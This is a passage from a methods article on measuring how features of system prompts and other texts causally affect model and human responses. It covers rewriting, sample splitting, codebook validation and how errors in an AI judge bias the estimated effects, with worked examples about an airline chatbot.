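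These simulations are a favorable test because Feldman and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the cleaned embeddings, so nothing the cleaning removed, other than the feature itself, could affect the outcomes. In practice, cleaning can also remove information about confounders that the researcher needs to adjust for.

In the airline's collection, if long prompts are coded as 1 and short ones as 0, length averages 0.8 for prompts with reasons and 0.2 for the others. Subtracting each group's average gives a cleaned length variable that averages zero in both groups, so a linear adjustment for it leaves the estimate at −8 points instead of the true −2. A more flexible method would lose the overlap between the groups. The cleaned variable is 0.2 or −0.8 for prompts with reasons and 0.8 or −0.2 for the others, so each value occurs in only one group.

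This bias is consistent with the theorem. If the controls do nothing, δ is 0.6 and L is 10 points, so the limit on the bias is 12 points, and the actual bias is 6. The cleaning procedure doesn't guarantee that δ is small. Feldman and colleagues reduce the risk of a large δ by using the same starting texts in both groups, which balances the subject matter but not the side effects of steering.

### Rewriting twice

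A simpler approach is to have a language model rewrite each text so that only the feature changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rewriter usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, fixes typos even when told to leave everything else alone. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the feature's effect with the effects of those other changes.

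Their solution is to rewrite the text again, back to its original state on the feature, and to compare the two rewrites. For a text *y* without the feature, the estimate is

R(rewrite of y with the feature) − R(that rewrite, rewritten without it)

where R is the outcome. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so its usual changes should cancel.

Suppose the model breaks a rule in 30% of conversations under an airline prompt that gives no reasons for its rules. A rewriter adds reasons, which lowers the rate by 2 points, but also tidies the prose, which lowers it by another 3. Comparing this rewrite (25%) with the original gives a drop of 5 points. Rewriting it again to remove the reasons gives 27%, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct drop of 2 points.

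Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In one test, they added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on the score. As they added more typos, the raw comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the vowel's effect, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the double rewrite also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the raw comparison did. Reward models' supposed preference for long answers may therefore come partly from other qualities of those answers.

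The cancellation assumes that the rewriter has the same side effects whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that those side effects change the outcome by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Adding a reason to a prompt could easily violate the first assumption. A rewriter that invents an explanation may also adopt a friendlier tone, then drop that tone when it deletes the explanation. If that tone lowered rule-breaking by one more point in the example, the estimate would be −3. Comparing the length, politeness and number of examples in the two rewrites would catch the more obvious cases.

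Rewriting also fails when the feature doesn't apply to a text. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the double rewrite became a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

People can do the editing instead. Tierney and colleagues had participants write 343 statements about gun control, climate change or immigration, then asked other people to change only how much intellectual humility each statement showed. New participants rated both versions. Humility made statements seem 0.57 points less aggressive on a five-point scale, but also slightly less informative and less persuasive. The researchers also used the raters' judgments of humility to discard the 6% of edits that had moved it in the wrong direction. This check doesn't test whether the editors kept everything else the same.

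### When another feature belongs to the treatment

One edit added "I'm no expert" to express humility. Those words are part of the treatment, just as the words of a reason are when an edit adds one, so researchers usually shouldn't adjust for the length they add.

Adjusting for a consequence of the feature can also mislead. Suppose adding a reason to a rule lowers rule-breaking by 2 points, and 1.5 of those points come from making the rule clearer. A researcher who scores each prompt's clarity and adjusts for it will report an effect of only 0.5 points. That is the effect reasons have apart from clarifying rules, but an airline deciding whether to add reasons needs to know the full effect of 2 points. Imai and Nakamura's definition of separability excludes such cases by requiring that the confounding features don't change when the feature of interest does.

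Clarity could also be a confounder if careful writers both explain their rules and write clearly in general. Researchers can handle this by cutting the reasons out of every prompt and scoring the clarity of what remains. The score then reflects the writer's general clarity but not the clarity that the reasons added.

Sometimes the unadjusted estimate is the right one to use. Tierney and colleagues distinguish the effect of reading documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature alone. In the airline's collection, the first effect is −8 points and the second is −2. A manager choosing which existing prompts to reuse can use the unadjusted −8, because the reused prompts keep their length. An employee adding a reason to one prompt should expect a change of −2 points.

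Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, define the comparison so that overlap holds automatically. They give each text a score for the feature, such as the share of raters who would call it formal, and never let the score reach 0 or 1. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.9, even the most formal text counts a little in the informal group. The estimate is then the effect of a shift toward more formal texts among those that people actually write. They also keep a text's content fixed and let only its style vary, since a teacher can reword a course description but can't change the course's subject. Other aspects of style may still change along with formality, so the result is more like the airline's −8 than its −2.

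### When the reader is a model

Imai and Nakamura tested their method on human ratings and simulated outcomes, while Feldman and colleagues used only simulated outcomes, so we can only infer that either method applies to system prompts. Random assignment is easier when the reader is a model. But overlap and separability are properties of the texts, so two features that are inseparable for people are also inseparable for a model.

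However, the confounding features may be different for a model, which might react to differences in formatting or tokenization that people would not notice. A human editor's judgment that two prompts are otherwise the same is therefore weaker evidence when a model will read them than when a person will.

Double rewriting has the best support here, because reward models are language models adapted to give scores. But the outcome for a system prompt is often a probability, and side effects may not add up in the same way near 0% or 100%. If including reasons has already reduced rule-breaking to 1%, tidier prose can't lower it by another 3 points. Testing on harder conversations, where the rates are less extreme, should reduce this problem.

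The limit from Lin and colleagues is probably more useful for a model's responses than for people's ratings. People's ratings vary for reasons that no description of the text can capture, which inflates σ. A model can answer the same conversations hundreds of times under each prompt, and averaging its answers leaves mainly the differences between prompts. Suppose the unexplained differences are typically 3 points (σ = 3) and ν is 2.5, as in the airline's collection. Even if omitted features explained all of these differences (C_Y = 1), the bias would be at most 7.5 × C_D points. A C_D of 0.3 could still account for the whole 2-point effect of reasons.

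Some studies have applied related methods to language models. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) sent polite and non-polite versions of the same prompts to GPT-4-Turbo and measured the length of the replies. Only one version in each pair was a rewrite, so other changes introduced by the rewriting could have affected reply length. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) applied double machine learning to a compressed embedding of each prompt. This can help people choose a better prompt, but each number in the embedding may mix tone, structure and other properties, so the estimates don't show which nameable feature made the difference.

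### Three hard cases

Sternness usually comes with commands, and whether a researcher can separate the two depends on how the codebook defines "command." If a command is a sentence in the imperative, a prompt can be stern without one ("Remarks about the weather are unacceptable") or include one without being stern ("Please leave the weather out of your replies"). If a command is any sentence that demands something, the first example is also a command, because it forbids weather talk. The researcher would then have to put the sternness elsewhere in the prompt, for instance in a description of the airline's management.

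Adding a reason to a rule always adds words, so a researcher who wants to hold total length fixed has to add other words to the comparison prompt or cut some from the prompt with the reason. Either change also affects the content. For example, repeating the rule as filler might emphasize it, and an irrelevant sentence might distract the model. Testing several kinds of filler would show how much the choice matters. If the estimated effect of the reason varies a lot between fillers, there is no single effect of reasons at a fixed length. Whole constitutions can be matched for length in the same way.

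Turning a prohibition into a positive duty is the hardest of the three edits to make without changing anything else. "Do not discuss the weather" permits every other subject, while "Discuss only flights and bookings" also excludes hotels, and "Refer weather questions to the national forecast" adds a task. Both rewrites change what the model is allowed or required to do, much as changing "Mrs." to "Mr." also changes the pronoun.

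A few prohibitions have exact positive equivalents. If an airline's chatbot can reply only in English or French, "Do not reply in English" and "Reply in French" require the same behavior. But only the positive version names the desired language. The negative version may also be clumsier, as it was in Zhan and colleagues' word-count test. Experiments on such rules can measure the effect of negative wording if they vary clumsiness separately, but the result may not apply to the many prohibitions that have no positive equivalent.

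## Finding a feature and measuring its effect on the same data

All the methods so far start from a feature that someone has already chosen, but people often get the idea for a feature from the data. A developer at the airline might read a few hundred transcripts, notice that the model breaks fewer rules under prompts that mention teamwork, and name this property "collaborative framing". The developer then measures rule-breaking in the same transcripts, finds that it is six points lower under those prompts, and reports six points as the effect of collaborative framing.

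Reading transcripts is a good way to get ideas, but here the developer used the same transcripts to choose the feature and to measure its effect. Egami and colleagues find two problems with this. One is a failure of identification, because another randomization could have led the developer to a different feature. The other is overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in one sample for real effects.

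### Categories that depend on the randomization

Egami and colleagues illustrate the first fault with an invented experiment on four people. Two, chosen at random, receive a treatment, and then all four write about a political topic. The text here is the outcome rather than the treatment, but the problem is the same.

| | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
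| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

The researcher reads the answers and creates a category for each topic that appears. If persons 1 and 2 receive the treatment, the only categories are morals and immigration. If persons 3 and 4 receive it, the only categories are taxes and polarization. Each of the other four ways to choose two people produces all four categories.

Two of the four people would write about taxes without the treatment and none would with it, so the true effect on writing about taxes is −50 percentage points. A researcher who had decided beforehand to count answers about taxes would estimate 0 in one of the six possible randomizations, −100 in another, and −50 in the remaining four. These estimates average −50, the true effect. A researcher who takes the categories from the answers would have no taxes category in the randomization that gives 0, because no one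 writes about taxes in it. The other five estimates average −60.

Statisticians judge an estimator by how its results would vary if the experiment were repeated. Egami and colleagues argue that bias and variance are undefined when each repetition might measure different things. In a 2018 preprint, they call the problem an "Analyst Induced SUTVA Violation". SUTVA is the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. An analyst who uses everyone's answers to determine the categories violates this assumption, because person 1's treatment can then change how the analyst codes person 4's answer.

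The airline's developer has the same problem. If the difficult messages had happened to go to other prompts, numbered lists might have stood out instead of teamwork. The effect of collaborative framing is well defined once someone has named the feature and said which prompts count as having it. But when the developer looks for a difference and then estimates it on the same data, the data determine which effect gets estimated, so the usual confidence interval can't be interpreted in the usual way.

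One solution is to assume that any randomization would have led to the same categories, but this is hard to defend when a person noticed them by reading. Another is to define the categories before looking at any text, but then the researcher may miss the important ones. With prompts, the researcher can also write the codebook from the prompts alone, without seeing the replies, so that the replies can't influence the choice of features. But this finds features that stand out to a human reader, and the model may respond to others.

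### Patterns that appear by chance

Suppose the developer tests 200 candidate features, none of which has any effect. About 10 will still pass a sound test at the 5% level, so reporting results from the original data would give about 10 false findings. If the developer tests those 10 again on fresh data, each has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 0.5 false findings will remain.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard remedy, makes the test stricter by dividing the threshold by the number of candidates, which here gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. A person reading transcripts can't apply it properly because they have no list of candidates to count. The developer noticed teamwork and will never know how many other patterns would have seemed equally striking if they had turned up. The developer can also define the feature in several ways. "Collaborative framing" might include the word "we" or only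 explicit mentions of a team, and choosing the version that gives the clearest difference adds more unrecorded tests. Checking that the category makes sense is not enough protection because, as Egami and colleagues point out, people find it easy to justify a pattern in text after the fact, even when it arose by chance.

Overfitting also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a feature truly lowers rule-breaking by 2 points and the standard error is also 2 points. An estimate has to reach about 3.9 points to pass the test, and about 17% of estimates will do so in the right direction. Those estimates average about 5 points, so a developer who reports only what passed would be right that the feature matters but would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.5 on average.

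### Splitting the data

Sample splitting removes both faults by using one part of the data to find the feature and another to measure its effect. Egami and colleagues recommend five steps.

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a test set, by default half and half. Set the test set aside before doing anything else, including routine cleaning of the text. A third party, such as a survey firm, can hold it.
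2. Use the training set to find a codebook function that is interpretable, relevant to the question, true to its labels and practical to apply.
3. Check the codebook on the training set and revise it as often as necessary. Then fix the labels, some example texts and the plan for the analysis, including any correction for testing several features.
4. Apply the finished codebook to the test set and estimate the effects.
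5. Check that the codebook still fits the texts in the test set, without changing it.

The most important rule is to use the test set only once. A researcher who revises the codebook after step 5 and estimates the effect again on the same test set is using it as training data.

Egami and colleagues had to rerun an experiment to follow this rule. In a survey experiment with 1,299 people, they asked what the government should do with a man who had entered the United States illegally, and varied whether he had a criminal record. They sorted the topics of the answers into prison, deportation and permission to stay. They then saw signs of additional categories in the test set, which meant that some labels were wrong. Relabeling would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited 1,094 new people and ran the experiment again. This time two members of the team labeled the topics independently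 before anyone opened the test set.

Splitting also reduces precision, since the standard error is about 1.4 times as large with half the data. But a strict correction on the full data also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the standard error on the full data is 1 point. With 200 listed candidates and a Bonferroni correction, an estimate has to reach 3.7 points to pass. After a split, an estimate from the test half has to reach only 2.8 points if the researcher carries over one feature, or 3.6 points each if they carry over five. Splitting therefore sets a lower threshold if the discovery stage narrows the list to five or fewer, though a real feature must also be noticeable in the training half. Splitting also works when nobody knows how long the original list was.

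The two parts don't have to be equal. Egami and colleagues also studied complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to see which features led to a timely response. They had more than 100,000 complaints, so they used 10% for discovery and kept 90% for estimation. Complaints about mortgages, credit scores and credit cards were more likely to get a timely response, while long narratives and detailed documentation made a timely response less likely.

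Nobody had randomized those complaints, and Egami and colleagues acknowledge that the writers' characteristics could bias the estimates. Splitting the sample does not remove confounding. If the airline's prompts about teamwork also tend to be longer, they will be longer in both halves, and an effect of length will look like an effect of teamwork in both.

A last objection is that the features a researcher finds depend on which texts are in the training half. Egami and colleagues accept this and compare it to two teams reading the same material and noticing different things. Each team can still get a valid estimate for the feature it chose. But a null result for one feature doesn't show that the texts had no effect, since another feature may have had one.

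### Letting a model find the features

A researcher doesn't have to find features by reading. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, developed a statistical model for the purpose, the supervised Indian buffet process. It describes each text by a row of zeros and ones, Zᵢ, that records which features the text has. It then explains both the words of the text, Xᵢ, and a reader's response, Yᵢ, by those features:

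Xᵢ = ZᵢA + noise

Yᵢ = Zᵢβ + noise

A contains the words that go with each feature, and β contains each feature's effect on the response. Fitting both equations together favors features that explain both the words and the response. A text can have any combination of features, whereas in ordinary topic models a text's topic shares add up to 100%, so more of one topic means less of another. This makes the effect of a single topic hard to interpret.

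Fong and Grimmer took 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates, removed the names, and had 1,886 people rate up to four candidates each on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a model to find ten features from 2,651 of the ratings, and they discuss five of them. For the other 2,652 ratings, they used the model to infer each biography's features from the words alone, then estimated the features' effects on those ratings.

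| Feature | Effect on rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Political experience | −2.3 | −4.3 to −0.2 |
| Legal experience | −2.3 | −4.3 to −0.3 |
| Advanced degree | +2.4 | +0.5 to +4.4 |
| Military record (first feature) | +3.2 | +1.3 to +5.1 |
| Military record (second feature) | +4.0 | +1.5 to +6.5 |

Ten features with no effect would produce an average of 0.5 false positives, so most of these effects are probably real. But only the two military features would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, so the penalty for lawyers needs more evidence.

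The causal interpretation also rests on the strong assumption that the discovered features capture everything in a text that affects the reader. Fong and Grimmer rely on this assumption to prove that randomly assigning the texts is enough to identify the effects. Their 2023 paper allows for unmeasured features, so it needs the further assumption about confounding.

Language models can now propose features in plain English. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, tested this on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers. One of the researchers had sorted the abstracts into two groups by whether they matched that researcher's interests. Gemini 1.5 Pro read half of the abstracts, labeled by group, and proposed five themes that might distinguish the groups. Another researcher then scored the other 100 abstracts on each theme from 0 to 3.

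Modarressi and colleagues report significant differences on four of the five themes. The largest was for causal inference, where the preferred abstracts averaged 1.45 and the others 0.24. One of the four, microeconomics, is doubtful. Gemini described the preferred group as more concerned with it, but human raters scored that group lower (0.55 against 0.89), and the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, going by the published figures. A stricter count would be three of five. Differences also tended to be slightly larger in the half of the data Gemini had learned from, a sign of mild overfitting.

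They also measured how much of the difference between the groups the themes captured. On the 100 held-out abstracts, guessing the larger group every time gave 71% accuracy, and Gemini reached 86% when it could use the full text. A simple classifier that used only the five human scores reached 85%, which is 93% of the improvement from 71% to 86%. One based on an older kind of topic model reached 73%, or 13% of that improvement. The gap between 85% and 86% is a single abstract, so it isn't meaningful, but the gap between 73% and 85% is large enough to suggest that language models find better features when there are few texts.

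This was a proof of concept without a randomized treatment. To apply the idea to system prompts, a researcher could show a language model some prompts that led to many broken rules and some that led to few, and ask how they differ. Sparse autoencoders can also suggest candidate features. Feldman and colleagues use them to generate hypotheses about text features and to steer the text. Both methods can propose far more features than a person would, so the held-out test becomes more important.

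*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how many plausible proposals can be wrong. In its method, one language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from an original model and a modified one and describes the difference. A second language model then has to use the description to tell which model wrote replies that were not used to produce it. The researchers correct for the number of descriptions tested. When the modified model had been trained to forget Harry Potter, the method produced 135 descriptions from one set of prompts, and none of them passed. On another set of prompts, about 10 of 50 passed, and these pointed to incomplete or incorrect answers.

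Pope and colleagues also tested cases where they knew what had changed, by adding to a Gemini model's prompt an instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. Almost every description passed (34.6 of 35 on average), but only 65% of the groups of prompts produced a description that matched the persona. Descriptions from the other groups usually named related but less specific traits. A description can therefore help tell two sets of replies apart without correctly naming what changed.

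### Keeping related prompts together

A survey researcher usually splits the data by respondent. A language model may give thousands of replies to each prompt, so splitting the replies at random would put every prompt in both halves.

Suppose the airline has 40 prompts and 1,000 replies to each. As in the earlier example, the behavior occurs in 30% of replies on average, and its rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points. An analyst considers 200 features that each occur in half of the prompts and have no effect. The analyst uses 500 replies to each prompt for discovery and the other 500 for testing, and calculates standard errors from the number of replies. About 125 of the 200 features will pass in the first half, and about 105 of those will pass again in the second.

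This happens because any 20 prompts differ from the other 20 by chance, typically by about 2.5 points. New replies to the same prompts reproduce that difference, while the standard error based on replies is only about 0.65 points. The analyst should instead put 20 prompts in each half, with all their replies, and treat each prompt as one observation. Then about 10 useless features will pass in the first half, and on average 0.5 of those will also pass in the second.

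It is also unclear whether the same biographies appeared in both halves of Fong and Grimmer's data. Each biography received about four ratings, and they describe splitting the ratings, but their abstract refers to "new texts" in the test set. If some biographies were in both halves, a feature that happened to occur in a few popular biographies could have appeared to have an effect in both.

Paraphrases leak information between the halves in the same way, because a reworded prompt keeps most of the original's other features. All versions of a prompt should go into the same half. Pope and colleagues kept all replies to a prompt together because they are so similar.

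Testing both halves of the prompts in the same situations can also mislead the researcher. If both halves use the same customer messages about storms, a feature that helps only with storms will look generally useful. The airline can divide its messages as well as its prompts, then run the training prompts on the training messages and the test prompts on the test messages. Also running the test prompts on the training messages would help show whether a failed result came from the new prompts or the new messages.

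If the airline can produce new prompts, it doesn't have to split its data. It can use all the old prompts for discovery, fix the codebook, and then run a new experiment on the new prompts, which is better than a split. This is more practical than in research on people, where every answer costs money, because a model can produce another million replies overnight. But new replies to the old prompts are no substitute for new prompts, as the 105 useless features show.

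New prompts aren't always available, however. A company studying 300 prompts written by its employees can't get 300 more on demand, and prompts written by a language model may not resemble them. The company then has to split the prompts it has.

### Tuning a prompt against one test set

Developers often improve a prompt by repeatedly changing it, running a fixed set of test questions, and keeping the change if the score goes up. Even if each comparison is sound, the final score comes from the same questions they used to select the prompt. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above that version's true level. The developer may then conclude that whatever feature distinguishes this version raised its score.

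Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested an optimizer in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. Across 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 points on held-out questions. Accuracy on the tuning questions improved in 12 of the runs, but in 3 of those 12 it fell on the held-out questions. When the optimizer received the test questions as feedback, accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when it did not.

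A small net change in the number of correct answers can hide many changes to individual answers. On one legal task, a revised prompt corrected 8 answers and made 9 wrong, out of 49. A developer who saw only the net loss of one might conclude that the revision had almost no effect.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) split their data more strictly in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They tuned the two system prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, using 24 tasks for feedback and another 24 to choose among seven candidates. They split the tasks by topic, so none of the 500 final test tasks shared a topic with the tuning tasks. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the tasks used for choosing, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test tasks.

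Lumer and colleagues found that the answers memorized from the training questions, which made up nearly half the words in the winning prompt, didn't raise the score even on the questions they came from. Memorization therefore doesn't explain the gap, though anyone reading the prompt could easily have thought it did. They attribute the gap to choosing the best candidate on a small number of tasks with a noisy judge. The prompt did improve scores on new topics, and a hand-written version of its general advice produced most of that improvement, which is much better evidence for the advice than its presence in a winning prompt.

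*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that small tuning sets make overfitting more likely. Testing on new questions from the same source may not reveal all of the overfitting. According to *TextReg* (2026), tuned prompts tend to accumulate narrow instructions that suit particular samples. These prompts can still work on held-out questions of the same kind but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks.

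*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, which applies double machine learning to prompt embeddings, shows how difficult it is to keep prompts separate. To vary the prompts for math problems, the researchers had a language model write two variants of one baseline instruction, then two variants of each of those, and so on. They combined 116 instructions with 29 sets of worked examples to make 201 prompts, and ran each on 185 problems, for 37,185 scored answers.

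They trained their model on 90% of the data and used the other 10% to test whether it could rank prompts correctly for unseen problems or prompts. They don't describe keeping related prompts on the same side of the split. The 201 prompts share 116 instructions, so a held-out prompt could easily have the same instruction as a training prompt, or be a close variant of one. This leakage would make the rankings look better than they are.

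Even so, the rankings were poor. Agreement with the true order, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06 for math, 0.13 for charts and 0.15 for data analysis. If there were no ties, these values would mean that 53% to 58% of pairs were in the right order. The same method without the causal adjustment did slightly worse, at 0.04, 0.10 and 0.13. The adjustment may help, but neither version is good at predicting which prompt will do better.

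The final comparison used new problems, which avoids the most basic form of this error. The method got 90.0% of 300 math problems right, and the best of nine alternatives got 89.3%, a difference of two problems. It led by six questions out of 400 on charts and about three out of 90 on data analysis. The researchers also credit the causal adjustment with a gain from 80% to 82% on the hardest math problems, which is two problems out of 100. The method came first on all three tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but margins this small could easily change with different questions or another run.

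## Checking that the codebook measures what its labels say

A test on new prompts can confirm that a codebook function predicts fewer broken rules, but not that its label is accurate. Suppose the airline's developer tests "collaborative framing" on new prompts and it still predicts fewer broken rules. If the codebook marks every prompt that contains the word "we", it also marks "We will close any conversation that breaks these rules." The effect would be real, but an employee who writes about teamwork without using that word might not see fewer broken rules.

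Label fidelity is Egami and colleagues' term for how well a label matches what the codebook picks out. In their 2018 preprint, the less the texts surprise someone who has read the label, the higher its fidelity. They also describe a tradeoff. A broad label such as "collaborative framing" makes a finding more interesting, while a narrow one such as "contains the word 'we'" is more accurate and gives other researchers a better chance of replicating the result.

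A study of prompts needs two codebooks, one to decide which prompts have the feature and one to decide which replies show the behavior, and both need checking.

### Agreement between coders

Researchers often start by having two people apply the codebook to the same texts independently. The share of texts on which they agree can be misleading, because coders often agree by chance when a feature is rare. If each coder marks 10% of prompts at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

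α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two coders agree on 90% of these prompts, alpha is only about 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44.

A high alpha doesn't guarantee that a codebook measures what its labels say, since two coders who both just search for the word "we" will agree perfectly, whatever the label is. Coders may also agree because they share habits that nobody wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes the outcome. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders were apparently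 using some rules that weren't in the codebook. A language model that applies the codebook has only the document, like the independent coders.

### Tests against hand-labeled examples

The next check compares the labels a judge assigns using the codebook with labels that people have carefully assigned by hand. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unmarked. Estimating sensitivity precisely takes many labels when the behavior is rare. If 10% of replies show the behavior, 200 random replies contain only about 20 true cases. A judge that finds 16 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.62 to 0.98. Adding replies that probably show the behavior helps, as long as the analysis accounts for the uneven selection.

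To find out what caused a poor score, Tai and Li have a person read five to ten texts from each major pattern of disagreement and check what the written rules imply. If the rules clearly support the hand label, the model made a mistake. If they clearly support the model's label, the hand label is suspect. If they are vague or contradictory, the codebook needs clarifying. Sometimes the rules can't settle a case without a new decision about what the concept means. For example, the airline's codebook may not specify whether "it is company policy" counts as a reason. A better model can't fix this, and training it to match the hand labels would only hide the gap in the codebook.

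Tai and Li tried this on the summit codebook and on one that sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. When Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, labeled a report as a government attack on civilians, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 46% of such reports. They chose their revisions before looking at a held-out sample, and the revisions reduced the targeted errors there. Some revisions also helped when another model, Gemma, did the labeling, but the effect of others depended on the model. Validation results therefore apply to a codebook and the model that applies it together, so the codebook needs a new check when a newer model replaces the judge.

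A model can also score well while ignoring the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that one project counts rallies in support of a politician as protests and another excludes them. A model that relies on its own idea of a protest will mislabel these rallies for at least one of the projects. One of their tests swaps the category names so that each name appears with another category's definition. A model that follows the definitions should change its answers accordingly. Another test adds a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, then adds mentions of elephants to some of the texts.

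The two small models tested this way did poorly, and one did slightly better in one comparison when the researchers removed the definitions and left only the names. Those models are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But the tests are easy to run, and they suit any study with an unusual definition. If the airline defines a "broken rule" to include polite hints about the weather, swapping labels would show whether the judge uses that definition or its own.

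Following a definition perfectly isn't enough if the definition is wrong. In simulations, Halterman and Keith (*What is a protest anyway?*, 2025) found that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction can by itself remove the bias caused by a badly defined concept.

### Using a codebook on other texts

According to Egami and colleagues, a concept can carry over from one collection of texts to another, but the codebook function that detects it is specific to the collection. In the United States, a codebook for right-wing populism in newspaper editorials might be based on skepticism about immigration, support for protectionism and affection for Donald Trump. In the United Kingdom, it should give more weight to dislike of the European Union. A score of 0.9 would mean different things in the two countries, so they recommend asking whether the effect has the same sign in both,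 rather than the same size.

System prompts have the same problem. A codebook that measures sternness by counting words such as "never" and "must" might work for customer-service prompts. In prompts for coding agents, these words may describe file formats and commands, so the codebook would mark dry technical text as stern. The airline would have to label some coding prompts by hand before using the codebook on them. A codebook for replies needs the same check when researchers move to another model, because one model may refuse by saying "I can't help with that" and another by changing the subject.

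### How a judge's errors change the effect

Suppose the airline wants its chatbot to volunteer bad news about delays. A language model judges whether each reply does so, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If the true rate is *p*, the judge reports

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

If a new prompt raises the true rate from 10% to 20% and the judge's measured rates are 17% and 24%, a true effect of 10 points appears as 7. When the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here. An imperfect judge that does better than chance therefore shrinks the effect but doesn't reverse it.

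Errors in coding the prompts also shrink the measured effect. Suppose half of the prompts give reasons, and a keyword rule marks 80% of those but also 10% of the rest. About 89% of the marked prompts then give reasons, as do 18% of the unmarked ones. If the mistakes are unrelated to anything else that affects the model's behavior, comparing the two groups captures only 71% of the effect of reasons. With errors from both the keyword rule and the judge, a true 10-point effect shrinks to about 5 points. If the keyword rule also picks out long prompts, the comparison mixes the effect of reasons with the effect of length.

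Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose 10% of replies are candid under both the old prompt and the new one. The new prompt includes the principle "Be candid with customers", and the replies start to repeat its wording ("To be candid with you..."). The judge sometimes labels the phrase itself as candor, which raises its false-positive rate from 10% to 20%.

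| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True cases the judge finds | 0.8 × 10% = 8% | 0.8 × 10% = 8% |
| Other replies it marks by mistake | 0.1 × 90% = 9% | 0.2 × 90% = 18% |
| Rate the judge reports | 17% | 26% |

The judge's labels show a 9-point improvement where there is none. Many researchers would accept its overall accuracy, which is 89% on the old replies and 80% on the new ones.

Incomplete validation can make the error larger. If the airline measured the judge's error rates only on replies to the old prompt, it would correct both reported rates with the same formula, (reported rate − 0.1)/0.7. The corrected rates would be 10% for the old prompt and 22.9% for the new one, so the false effect would grow to almost 13 points. With the right false-positive rate for the new prompt, 0.2, its corrected rate is (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6 = 10%, the same as the old prompt's.

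The judge therefore needs validation in every condition. Keeping the system prompt out of the judge's input helps, but the replies can still echo the prompt's wording. A direct test is to add "To be candid with you" to replies that contain no bad news and count how many verdicts change.

### False conclusions from automated labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labeling errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from smaller models for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humor to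 over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and settings.

A conclusion counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one the human labels support. This exaggerates the problem near the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%, because a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06. Newer models may also label more accurately, but a model's labeling accuracy explained much less of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion than the task did. That risk was also not correlated with how well human coders agreed with one another, so good agreement doesn't guarantee that a model's labels will lead to the right conclusion.

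They also measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a false result by choosing among these models and a handful of paraphrased prompts. At least one choice produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and a significant effect in the wrong direction in 68.3% of the cases with a true difference. Yet the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could account for. Both findings can hold because a wording can give the desired answer in a particular study without being better on average. Researchers should therefore choose the judge and its prompt before they see the effect, for the same reason they split their samples.

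### Correcting the judge with a small hand-labeled sample

A researcher can combine many cheap labels from a judge with a few expensive ones from people. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both do this. For a simple rate, the idea is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + average of (hand label − judge's label) on the hand-labeled replies

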